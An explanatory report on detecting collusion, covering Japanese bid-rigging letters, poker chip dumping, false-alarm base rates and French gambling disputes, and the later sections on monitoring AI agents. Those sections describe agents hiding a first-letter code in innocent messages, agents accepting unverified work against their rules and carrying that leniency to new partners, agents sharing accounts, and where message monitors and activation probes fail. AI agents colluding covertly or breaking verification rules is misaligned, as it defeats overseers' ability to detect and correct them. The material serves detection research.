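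Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, applied this test to just over 4,000 firms, along with a similar one that compares the scores of firms with nearly equal prices. On the price test, luck alone should have pushed about 5% of honest firms across the threshold, but 15% of all firms crossed it, so at most one in three flagged firms was a false positive due to luck. Kawai and Nakabayashi then inspected each flagged firm's chart and kept the 240 clearest cases, of which they estimated about 2% were false positives. This estimate assumes that their visual inspection was at least as reliable as a stricter numerical threshold. It also doesn't count honest firms that behave in ways the model leaves out.

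In February 2019, they sent letters to 107 of these firms, explaining the price and score tests and showing each firm its own suspicious results. The other 133 received no letter. Among the letter recipients flagged by the price test, narrow losers had asked for about 2.0% more than the winners before the letters and 0.3% more afterward. In the comparison group, the difference fell only from 1.9% to 1.4%. If the letters had no effect, randomly choosing which firms got them would produce such a large relative drop less than 5% of the time.

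The firms don't seem to have started competing. Winning bids stayed at around 95% of the reserve price, and the quality of the winning proposals didn't improve. Instead, losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose. Those bids received the lowest possible quality rating or none at all, so their scores were no longer close to the winner's and the price test didn't include them.

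Investigators can also count such hopeless bids, and a qualified firm's failure to bid seriously is a well-known warning sign. The ring could have avoided both signals by lowering the winning price until its better firms could lose with believable bids, but it would have given up part of its profit from colluding.

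## Tests that are possible because the players are software

An overseer, meaning whoever runs or audits an AI agent, can often test how the agent would have acted in different circumstances. The agent's action depends on the model, the text the model received (the *prompt*) and some random choices, so the overseer can save the prompt, change one detail and ask for the decision again as many times as it likes. Nobody can do the same with a construction firm by rerunning an old auction to see what it would have bid against strangers instead of its partners.

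The overseer may also have better records than a poker site, which can record Ana's cards and her fold but not her phone call with Ben. An AI agent's prompt usually contains its private instructions, its notes and the messages it has received, so a full log may include the equivalent of that call. Some overseers can also record a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text.

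Reading the logs is the easiest test. If they show that an agent was instructed to lose to Ben, the overseer needs no further experiment. The tests below are for cases where the logs contain no such clear evidence.

### Rewording a message

Denamganaï designed a replay test in October 2026 to catch agents that hide a code in innocent-looking messages. It uses a version of Agrawal and colleagues' simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same language model. In the markets that use a code, two sellers, A and B, share a bonus. B's private instructions tell it to hold its asking price if A's message starts with the letter S and to lower the price if the message starts with L.

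A's messages came from a script of short remarks, each with an S version and an L version that meant the same thing. For example, "Steady demand today" and "Looks like steady demand today" would give B opposite orders, but the other sellers would read both as the same routine comment.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose an hour in which B received a message from A, and take the exact prompt that B saw.
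2. Have another language model reword A's message without changing its meaning.
3. Run B five times on the original prompt, five more times on the same prompt, and five times on the reworded version.
4. Sort the replies by whether B lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its asking price.
5. Repeat this with an outsider in B's seat. The outsider is a fresh copy of the same model with B's role and the public history, but without B's private instructions, memory or notes.

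To compare two sets of replies, Denamganaï uses the *total variation distance*,

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of replies in each set that chose action *a*. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. An agent's reaction to the wording is then the average over the sampled hours of

TV(original, reworded) − TV(original, original again).

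The final score is B's reaction minus the outsider's. Subtracting the outsider's reaction removes changes that would have happened anyway, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

Suppose B holds its price in all five original replies. In the repeat, it holds four times and raises once, a distance of 0.2 from the original. After the rewording, it holds twice and lowers three times, a distance of 0.6. B's reaction is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the outsider's distance is 0.2 in both comparisons, its reaction is 0 and the score for that hour is 0.4.

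Denamganaï ran ten markets of each of five kinds and replayed at least 40 hours from each kind. For comparison, a separate language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion in the market.

| Market | Replay score (95% interval) | Markets the message reader flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 |
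| Shared bonus, A states its plan openly | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 |
| Code and a stated plan that agrees with it | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 9 |
| Code and a stated plan that contradicts it | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | Same ten markets as the row above |

The replay test separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader did not, since it flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion and only 6 of the 10 with the code alone. It never named A and B as the pair. Its flags had some basis, though, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors.

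A second monitor read only A's messages and answered "no" in all 50 markets. In the markets with only a code, it could not have done better, because the script produced the same mix of messages whether or not B knew the code.

A replay is informative only if the rerun agent behaves like the original. Denamganaï checked this by rerunning the original prompts without changes. The most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of the hours tested in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

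### What rewording can't find

The most serious gap is collusion through shared incentives. In the markets with a shared bonus and neutral messages, B had a reason to help A but no coded messages to read, and the score was about zero. Many deliberate losses would look like this. If an owner has told an agent to lose to a certain account whenever the pot is large, the two agents don't need to exchange messages.

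The test also misses codes that depend on what a message is about. If any mention of the weather means "hold", a reworded message that still mentions the weather will carry the same signal. And since the test changes only the latest message, it would miss an arrangement the agents made earlier.

The experiment was also easier than a real investigation. B mentioned the code in its notes in all 40 of the sampled hours from the markets with only a code, so an overseer with full logs could have read it there. The test would be more valuable if two agents had picked up a code in training and never written it down. But then a fresh copy of the same model might know the code too, which would shrink the difference between partner and outsider. Denamganaï suggests checking for this with an outsider that runs on another company's model, but has not yet tried it.

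### Replacing the partner with a stranger

A replay could also test a loss directly. This is an extrapolation from Denamganaï's method, not something that experiment tried. The overseer takes a decision in which the agent lost to a suspected partner, replaces the partner's name with a stranger's, and runs both versions many times. The result is

*D* = average value given away to the partner − average value given away to the stranger,

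where a value function or a market price determines how much each action gives away.

Suppose Ana, an AI agent, holds the winning pair of kings. Ben bluffs with a $100 bet, and folding would give him $300. In 20 runs where her opponent is named Ben, Ana folds 16 times, so she gives away an average of 0.8 × $300 = $240. In 20 runs where the same opponent is named Carla, she folds 4 times and gives away an average of $60. The difference, *D*, is $180, with a standard error of about $38, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

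The overseer should change the name only where the game identifies the opponent. If Ana's private instructions are "let Ben win" and the overseer replaces every "Ben" with "Carla", they will become "let Carla win" and she will fold just as often. The overseer should also try several strangers' names, in case the model reacts to one for an unrelated reason.

This test has two advantages over marginal impact scores, which compare how a player treats a partner and outsiders across many different hands. The cards stay the same in every rerun, so the overseer doesn't need thousands of hands to average out the luck of the deal. The test would also work at a table with only two players, like Crow and Finch's, because the invented stranger serves as the outsider.

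But a single hand can make an honest agent look guilty. Ana may fold to Ben more often because she knows he rarely bluffs. Suppose he bets on five hands and bluffs on only one. Compared with calling, folding costs her $300 on the bluff and saves her $100 on each of the other four. The table compares an honest Ana with one who is Ben's partner and can tell from a signal when he is bluffing.

| | Folds to Ben | Folds to a stranger | Given to Ben | Given to the stranger | *D* |
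|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Ana | On all five hands | Half the time on every hand | −$100 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Ben's partner | Always on the bluff, half the time otherwise | Half the time on every hand | +$100 | −$50 | +$150 |

On the bluff alone, *D* is +$150 for both versions of Ana. Over all five hands, the honest Ana saves money by adapting to Ben, while the colluding Ana loses money. The overseer therefore has to replay a fair sample of the hands against Ben, including ones that didn't look suspicious.

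Partners who recognize each other by their style of play are harder to catch. Southampton's prisoner's dilemma programs identified each other by their opening moves, so changing their names would have made no difference. If Ana recognizes Ben by an odd bet size and the overseer changes only the name, she will fold to "Carla" too, and *D* will be zero. The overseer could also replace Ben's past bets, but then even an honest Ana would play differently, because she uses those bets to work out how often he bluffs. The overseer would again have to check whether the change made her richer or poorer.

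An agent may also carry its behavior over to a new partner, as Cahyono found in *Sticky Collusion* (2026). Pairs of agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing a complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the agents were required to reject everything, but usually earned more by accepting. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed it with one thing changed.

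In one version, the reward stopped and a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of earlier episodes, replaced one of the agents. The newcomer never accepted unverified work. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted it more often when their original partner stayed, in 88% and 100% of decisions respectively. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent about the replacement made no difference.

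Replacing the partner's name would probably reveal little about such an agent, because much of its leniency carried over to the newcomer. The agent was still breaking the rule, so an overseer who took a low score as evidence of compliance would be wrong.

Deleting both agents' memories ended the behavior in every history. So an overseer could also rerun a suspicious game without the losing agent's memory of past games. If the agent no longer loses, something in those past games probably caused the loss, although the cause could still be honest learning about the opponent.

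### Detecting collusion from activations

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) would ideally count agents as colluding only if removing a message between them would have stopped the harmful action. Checking this requires rerunning the interaction, which isn't always possible, so they used a weaker definition and looked for signs of collusion in the agents' activations.

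The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to tell two groups of activations apart. To train and test the probes, they built a benchmark called NARCBench, first released in April 2026. Its core tasks are 50 committee decisions, such as which patient should receive a liver transplant. Four agents discuss each case in public and vote. In the collusion version, two of them have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for a particular option. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluding agents had clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

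The probe learns a direction *d* that separates colluders from honest agents in the same runs. An agent's score is *z* · *d*, where *z* is its list of activations, so a higher score means the agent's activations look more like a colluder's. Rose and colleagues combined the four agents' scores in several ways. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.7. This suits a committee with exactly two colluders, but an overseer usually won't know how many there are.

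Each result is an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two collusive runs score 9 and 4 and two honest runs score 6 and 1, the collusive run scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

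Rose and colleagues trained the probes only on the committee tasks and tested them on two new sets of tasks. In one, two agents cooperate at blackjack by hiding information about the cards in their table talk. The other contains six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The table gives the best of five scoring methods in each case.

| Model | Committee tasks | Blackjack | Other new tasks |
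|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which one works best. The method that scored 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B on the new tasks scored only 0.48 for Qwen3-32B.

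A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusive runs when its false positive rate is kept low. On the new tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false positive rate of 1%. The test was too small to measure a 1% rate precisely, because it had only 36 honest runs and one false alarm would have been almost 3% of them.

In blackjack, the probes did much better than most monitors that read the table talk. Qwen3-32B, used as a monitor, caught 1 of 20 collusive games. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, marked all 40 games as suspicious, including the 20 honest ones. When given examples from the committee tasks, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games with no false alarms. When also given examples of this kind of card counting, it got all 40 games right, but to provide those examples an overseer would have to know in advance what to look for.

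### An instruction or a decision?

In NARCBench, only the colluding agents had instructions to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't detect whether an agent had decided to follow it. An overseer who has the prompts can find the instruction by reading them, without a probe.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The published NARCBench probe did not distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe whose training examples included refusers scored 1.00. But the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence saying that they had declined, and the probe's score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages from the test text.

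They also found that the timing of a test can inflate its results. A simple rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A detector of deliberate losses could have the same problem if researchers tested it only after the chips had moved.

Activations seem to contain some information about the decision to collude itself. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into the colluders' models so that no prompt mentioned it, and the probes scored 0.995. This is encouraging for cases where the logs show no sign of collusion, although the probes may have detected some other effect of that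 training.

Results are weaker for agents that start colluding without instructions. Rose and colleagues applied their NARCBench probes to the kind of work-checking task that Cahyono later used, where agents may start accepting unverified work without being told to. The best of the five methods scored 0.728, and three were no better than guessing. The agents mentioned the collusion in their written explanations in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds, so a monitor that read those explanations would have had little evidence of it. Rose and colleagues are not sure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

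### Finding a pair without labels

The probes need examples of known collusion, which an overseer may not have. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (November 2026) proposes a method, J-PACT, that doesn't need them. J-PACT translates each model's activations into words the model is inclined to output at that moment, whether or not it does. It then looks for pairs of agents that share more of these words with each other than with the rest of the group.

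Let *z*(*i*, *c*) be the share of agent *i*'s activations that the technique assigns to word *c*. The overlap between agents *i* and *j* is

*g*(*i*, *j*) = √[*z*(*i*, *c*) × *z*(*j*, *c*)].

J-PACT takes the overlap between two agents, subtracts the pair's average overlap with outsiders, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose there are four agents, and the word "mislead" has a share of 0.09 for A, 0.04 for B, and 0.01 each for C and D. The overlap between A and B is √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. A's overlap with each outsider is 0.03 and B's is 0.02, an average of 0.025, so the pair scores 0.035 for this word. J-PACT averages these scores over words, layers of the model and rounds of conversation, and gives the run the score of its highest-scoring pair.

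Averaged over four models, J-PACT had an AUROC of 0.921 on the NARCBench committee tasks, compared with 0.993 for the trained probes. On blackjack it scored 0.991, almost the same as the probes. Its AUROC on the committee tasks improved with more evidence, from 0.781 after one round of discussion to 0.921 after three.

J-PACT scored only 0.519 on the other new tasks, which is close to guessing. It relies on honest agents having similar roles, so that only a secret arrangement would give two of them something special in common. In those tasks, the agents had different jobs, such as developer and reviewer, and two honest agents with related jobs could share many words. J-PACT also had only one round to analyze.

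In the committee tasks, only the colluders had read instructions to mislead the others, so J-PACT may partly be detecting those instructions, as the probes did. The blackjack experiments offer some evidence that it detects more than the instructions. The researchers altered the activations of the agent receiving the hidden signals by swapping two words that represented high and low card counts. The agent misread 2% of low counts as high without the swap and 57% with a strong version of it, so it was apparently using those activations to decode its partner's message.

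With four agents, J-PACT can't distinguish the colluding pair from the pair made up of the other two agents. When it flagged a committee run, the pair it ranked highest was one of these two 99% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. An overseer would still have to investigate all four agents.

No NARCBench task involves one agent losing money to another, so it is unknown how well either method would detect a payment. Both methods also require access to the models' activations. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out that developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs a model with public weights (the numbers that define it). J-PACT also needs the agents to be copies of the same model, so it could not compare two shopping agents that run on different companies' models, even if both companies shared their activations.

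## Why most alarms can be false

A detector can classify 99% of pairs correctly and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Colluding pairs are so rare that the small percentage of honest pairs it flags by mistake can outnumber them.

### Half a million pairs

Suppose a poker site has 1,000 accounts. Each account can be paired with 999 others, which makes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 different pairs. Ten of these pairs collude. The site's detector catches 99% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

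| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 10 | 9.9 |
| Honest | 499,490 | 4,995 |

Only about one alarm in 500 is true. If staff spend three minutes on each alarm, they need 250 hours to find the ten pairs.

A higher catch rate would hardly help, because there are only ten pairs to catch. The site has to lower *f*, the share of honest pairs that it flags. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarms must also number 9.9:

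*f* × 499,490 = 9.9, so *f* ≈ 0.00002.

That is about 2 in 100,000, or 1/500 of 1%. *f* would have to be about 2 in a million for nine in ten alarms to be true.

As the site grows, a smaller share of its alarms is true. If it doubles to 2,000 accounts and 20 colluding pairs, the number of possible pairs rises to 1,999,000, and only one alarm in 1,000 is true. Looking for groups of three also adds to the problem, since even the original 1,000 accounts form 166 million such groups.

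The site can reduce false alarms by ignoring pairs that have played few hands together. Suppose only 5,000 pairs have played at least 200 hands together, and all ten colluding pairs are among them. The same detector then raises about 50 false alarms alongside its ten true ones. But this rule would exclude Crow and Finch, the thief's two accounts, which needed only a few large pots.

### How the error rate grows

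This example assumes an error rate of 1%. A real site has to estimate its error rate, and the true rate is often higher than the estimate.

One reason is that sites run many tests on the same data. If a site runs 20 unrelated tests and each flags 1% of honest pairs, then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of honest pairs are flagged at least once, which is about 91,000 pairs. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each of the 20 tests may flag only 0.05% of honest pairs. If the tests overlap a lot, this is stricter than necessary and lets more colluders through.

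Repeating one test every night causes the same problem. If the site checks once, a threshold of three standard errors flags one honest pair in 740. If the site keeps checking as new hands come in and flags a pair the first time it crosses the threshold, it will eventually flag every honest pair by chance.

Investigators can also go wrong by starting with something strange and then calculating how unlikely it was. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 100,000 should occur in about five of the site's 499,500 pairs. In 2022, an amateur in a live-streamed poker game at the Hustler Casino in California called a huge bet with a very weak hand and won a $270,000 pot. Her opponent accused her of cheating. People picked that hand out of all the hands ever streamed because it was odd, so its oddness was weak evidence of cheating. An investigation that reportedly cost more than $100,000 found no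 conclusive evidence of wrongdoing.

Groups are even easier to pick after the fact. Every losing player has five opponents who won the most from them, so an investigator who selects those five may find their winnings suspicious even if nobody colluded. A fairer test would choose the group using one month's hands and measure its winnings in the next.

Setting a threshold also requires known cases, which were scarce in the video game that Greige and colleagues studied and unavailable for Polymarket. Known honest pairs are just as necessary. To be 95% confident that a detector flags fewer than 2 honest pairs in 100,000, a site would have to run it on about 150,000 known honest pairs with no false alarms.

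A site's known cases of collusion are only the ones it caught. Suppose 100 pairs collude, and 20 of them share a device. The site catches all 20, but only 4 of the other 80. In its records, 20 of 24 colluding pairs shared a device, so a rule that flags shared devices seems to catch 83% of colluders when it catches 20%. The records list the other 76 pairs as honest, so if a better detector flags one of them, the site will count it as a false alarm.

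### What counts as a false alarm

Error rates from different organizations are hard to compare because "false" can mean several things. Suppose a bank's anti-money-laundering system raises 1,000 alerts. Analysts close 900 after a quick look and examine the other 100. They report 40 to the authorities, who investigate 4.

| An alert is "false" if | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| An analyst closes it after a quick look | 90% |
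| The bank does not report it | 96% |
| The authorities do not investigate it | 99.6% |

None of these invented figures measures how many customers were innocent, because an analyst can close an alert about a real launderer and the authorities may lack the staff to follow up a good report. In trade surveillance, an exchange may likewise close an alert on a money pass if it can't show that the traders arranged it.

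Greige and colleagues' results show how quickly alarms can become less reliable further down a ranked list. The game's designers thought that most of the top 20 pairs in the first dataset were probably colluding. Of all 288 flagged pairs, however, only 72 matched the expected pattern of meeting in more than six matches, landing close together and finishing within three places of each other on average. The more suspicious half of the list contained 65 of these pairs, so about 45% of that half matched the pattern, compared with 5% of the other half. A "false" alarm here means a pair that doesn't match the pattern, which isn't quite the same as an innocent pair.

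Complaints from players can be just as unreliable. The designers estimated that the game had 500 colluders a month and received about 2,000 reports of suspected collusion. If players had reported every colluder once, three in four reports would have been about innocent players. That share could be lower if many players reported the same colluder.

Successful complaints against gambling sites are another possible measure of false alarms. *Rapport d'activité du médiateur des jeux 2025* (2026), published by the French gambling regulator ANJ, covers 1,007 disputes between players and operators that the mediator's office dealt with in 2025. Operators revised their own decisions in 220 of them. But most complaints concerned sports betting, many had nothing to do with fraud, and an operator may give way just to end an argument.

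### Players who fought back

In one French dispute, a poker player won about €550 from an opponent in a cash game, and the site blocked the winner's account for chip dumping. According to ANJ's *Rapport annuel 2021* (2022), the opponent had put in about half the money on the table with bad hands, then folded every time the winner raised.

This was fairly strong evidence. Suppose the loser has €100 and bets €50, and the winner matches it and raises by another €50. The loser must pay €50 more to stay in for a chance at €150, which makes sense if the chance of winning is at least one in four. Before the shared cards are dealt, even a poor hand often has that chance. A beginner might fold anyway, but folding every time looks deliberate.

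The site let the winner keep €50 and returned €500 to the loser. When the winner asked for the €500, the mediator replied that a site can't confiscate a player's money on its own authority but can cancel a fraudulent session. The mediator thought it logical to put both players back where they had started.

A court in Nice ruled on a dispute over a much larger sum in 2025. ANJ's *Guide en matière de lutte contre la fraude* (2026), a fraud guide for gambling operators, reprints parts of the ruling. A woman's PokerStars account had won €150,312.91 in a tournament with 6,430 players. PokerStars concluded that her partner had been playing on her account. His own account had been knocked out of the same tournament, hers had logged in six minutes later, and the two accounts used the same devices.

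In a call with PokerStars, a player said she might bluff with a seven and a two, the worst starting hand, but her account had immediately folded all 112 weak hands it was dealt. The court upheld the closure of her account, and ANJ notes that it also accepted the redistribution of the winnings to the other players.

In another case, the French site Winamax suspended three members of a poker school for six months for sharing records of their opponents' hands. The players' own promotional video showed that one of them had records of 134,860 hands against one opponent and 169,749 against another, while Winamax said he had played only 29,749 and 24,950. In 2024, the Paris appeal court ruled that the players had failed to show that their suspensions were clearly unlawful, which was a narrower question than whether they had colluded.

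In 2025, a Paris court ruled against the sports-betting company Winamax, which had accused a customer of letting several people use his account. Winamax cited bets placed within seconds of each other, a change in his betting habits and the very low probability that he would win all the bets. The court pointed out that one person can place bets quickly by keeping several browser tabs open. It added that if improbable wins proved fraud, Winamax would be offering bets that customers could only lose.

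Operators won seven of the eight cases in the guide's appendix, but the share of alarms that are correct may differ, because few players go to court over €50 and operators may settle weak cases before a judge sees them.

### What accused players learn

French gambling operators that close a player's account must tell the player why, normally within three working days. ANJ, the French gambling regulator, says operators can't withhold winnings on suspicion alone, and that a player's failure to answer questions may increase the suspicion but isn't proof. The fact that relatives log in from the same device doesn't prove that they share an account.

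The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Administrative Clarification Regarding Player Funds Confiscations* (2024) sets out a longer procedure for confiscating money from online gambling accounts. The operator first files a fraud report and waits 30 days in case the state police want it to stop. It then tells the player how much it intends to take and how to appeal. The player has 30 days to appeal, and the operator must wait 45 days before taking anything.

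Even then, it can take only winnings. If Finch held $1,000 and had deposited $100, the operator could confiscate $900.

Players use the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Challenge to Appeal Intent to Confiscate Funds Form* (2026) to explain why they object to a confiscation. However, the 2024 instructions don't require operators to include their evidence in the confiscation notice, so a player who knows only the amount may struggle to do more than deny wrongdoing.

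Review is weaker elsewhere. The French mediator can request evidence and propose a solution but can't decide who is telling the truth. Either side can also withdraw, as Winamax did in 126 cases in 2025, more than a third of its total. Card Player notes that GGPoker holds a license from Curaçao, which provides little oversight, so the site's contract largely determines its customers' rights.

In competitive video gaming, a game's publisher may both write the rules and punish players. Esports News UK's *You're potentially taking away a career* describes a ban by Bandai Namco over suspicions that one player had let another win a qualifying match. Bandai Namco's published rule on collusion was a single sentence. Ian Smith, the commissioner of an esports integrity body, guessed that 500 players were trying to appeal against various penalties from publishers.

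Players who think a site has missed real colluders may also have trouble getting a court to hear their case. Two Party Poker customers sued in Ohio, claiming the site had knowingly let others team up against them. According to Gambling and the Law's *Trial in Gibraltar or Jail in Ohio*, a US appeals court upheld the site's terms, under which all disputes had to go to the courts of Gibraltar.

### Does explaining the evidence help cheats?

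Operators often refuse to explain a decision because they don't want to reveal how their controls work. The worry is reasonable, since the Japanese construction firms that received letters about their suspicious bidding seem to have changed how they lost bids instead of starting to compete.

But those letters explained the test itself. A poker site can instead give the facts: "You lost these 12 hands to this account, and both accounts used the same phone." It doesn't have to reveal the threshold, the other signals it checked or how it recognized the phone. A guilty player already knows about the hands and the phone, though not that the site noticed them. An innocent player might explain that the other account belongs to a roommate.

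The French mediator follows roughly this approach. According to the 2021 report, the mediator asks operators for detailed accusations and facts, then passes on the facts without describing the methods. In a case about a player's links to a person banned from gambling, the mediator insisted that the player have a chance to explain or dispute the links. According to the 2025 report, the mediator still has to keep some of the evidence from players.

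### Combining signals

A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a signal. It is the share of colluding pairs that show the signal, divided by the share of honest pairs that do. The detector in the first example has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

The odds that a flagged pair is colluding are

odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

With ten colluding pairs and 499,490 honest ones, the starting odds of collusion are about 1 to 50,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 99 gives about 1 to 500, as before. For even odds, the site needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, which no single signal is likely to provide. If several signals are independent, the site can multiply their ratios.

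| Signal | Colluding pairs | Honest pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same home address | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| Often at the same table | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Losses mostly in one direction | 50% | 2% | 25 |

The product is 300 × 60 × 25 = 450,000. That makes the odds about 9 to 1, so a pair with all three signals has a 90% chance of being guilty.

But roommates often play together. Suppose half, instead of 1%, of the honest pairs who share an address also often sit at the same table. For pairs at the same address, the second signal's likelihood ratio is then only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The product falls to 300 × 1.2 × 25 = 9,000, and the chance of guilt drops from 90% to 15%.

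Counting the pairs shows why. On average, 0.9 colluding pairs have all three signals. If the signals were independent, only 0.1 honest pairs would have them too. With the roommates, the number is

499,490 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 5.

The site would be wrong about five of every six pairs it accused, while believing that it was wrong about one in ten.

Results from repeated matches can also be correlated, because strong teams keep doing well. Greige and colleagues found that 6,771 of more than 110,000 pairs finished, on average, in the top ten and within two places of each other. There were perhaps 500 colluders a month, so most of these pairs were probably honest.

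Evidence from a separate source is usually more useful than another measurement of the same behavior. The phone call in the Nice case is an example, because sharing a home and a computer would not explain why the woman described a style of play so different from her account's. A complaint from another player adds much less if it concerns the same hands the software flagged.

Judges also combine clues, although they don't multiply numbers. In a 2024 sports-betting case, a court in Lyon said a sudden rise in a customer's betting didn't prove fraud by itself. It ruled against her after also considering simultaneous log-ins with another account and the fact that she couldn't remember a bet of more than €7,500 from four days earlier.

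### Watching a pair for longer

With more hands, a site can set a stricter threshold without missing more colluders. The table uses the earlier example of a player who leaks 0.1 big blinds per hand to a partner, with a standard deviation of 9 big blinds.

| Threshold (standard errors) | Honest pairs flagged, out of 499,490 | Hands needed to catch 99% of such leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 4,995 | 175,000 |
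| 3 | 675 | 230,000 |
| 4.11 | 10 | 335,000 |

The last row requires less than twice as many hands as the first and has 99.8% fewer false alarms. But at 75 hands an hour, two people would need almost 4,500 hours to play 335,000 hands. The false-alarm figures also depend on average results following a bell curve. A few enormous pots can make extreme results more common than they would be under a bell curve, so a site should check the threshold against its own records.

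Observing more hands removes false alarms caused by luck, but not those caused by players' habits. Suppose that in 200 of the honest pairs, a strong player really does win 0.1 big blinds per hand from a weak one. After 335,000 hands, the test flags 198 of these pairs, and fewer than one alarm in 20 is true. The site would have to check whether the weak player loses just as much to everyone else. It would need to do the same check for the accidental helpers in the poker experiment.

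### Matching the action to the evidence

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth reviewing if the review is cheap. Suppose stopping a colluding pair saves $1,000 and a three-minute review costs $1.50. The review is worthwhile if the chance of collusion is above 1.5/1,000, or 0.15%. The first detector's alarms have a 0.2% chance of being true, so they are just worth reviewing. But the designers in Greige and colleagues' study needed three minutes for clear cases. If the average review took five minutes, the reviews would cost more than they saved.

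A similar calculation shows how much evidence a harsher action needs. If an action saves *L* when the pair is guilty and costs *H* when it is innocent, it is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above

*H*/(*H* + *L*).

Suppose delaying an honest player's withdrawal by a day does $20 of harm, and wrongly confiscating the money does $5,000 of harm, including the dispute and the lost customer.

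| Action | Harm if innocent | Saving if guilty | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the withdrawal by a day | $20 | $1,000 | 2% |
| Confiscate the money | $5,000 | $1,000 | 83% |

By this standard, the roommates with a 15% chance of guilt could face a delay and some questions, but should keep their money. If the site had treated the three signals as independent, it would have confiscated the money.

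The harm to a player banned by mistake is hard to measure, especially if the player loses an account that took years to build. Greige and colleagues think it is better to miss some cheaters than to ban an innocent player.

A site can also reduce the harm by choosing a milder penalty. If players have used a cash game to make a loan, which French law prohibits, ANJ recommends returning the money to the lender before closing the accounts. For other poker collusion, it recommends dividing the illegitimate winnings among the other players and returning any legitimate balance to the account holder.

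Some French operators instead deduct up to 50% of the balance as a fee when they close an account for fraud, and told the mediator that this deters cheating. They also make money from the fee when the alarm is false. ANJ warns that the law presumes such penalties unfair if clearly disproportionate, and recommends a fixed upper limit on any percentage fee.

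## What carries over to monitoring AI agents

Poker sites, exchanges and auction authorities use methods built for people. These methods rest on five assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

| Assumption | A method that relies on it | What can differ with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| An account stands for a lasting person | Banning a cheat | An owner can copy or rename an agent cheaply |
| Skill is stable | Comparing a bad call with the player's past play | An update can change how the agent plays overnight |
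| Cooperation needs an agreement | Looking for messages that arranged a trade | Copies of one model can act alike without any contact |
| The gain ends as money | Checking withdrawals | The gain may be computing time, ratings, task credit or training reward |
| One operator sees the whole record | Comparing both sides of a trade | Each company may hold only its own agent's records |

### Accounts that don't stand for one agent

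Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer could respond to a ban on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with its parameters shifted by 1% and a clean record. They don't cite a case of this, but the worry is reasonable because software is easy to copy.

Several agents can also share one account. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that during a 2026 security test, some agents used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The history of such an account mixes the behavior of several agents, so it is a poor guide to how any one of them usually acts.

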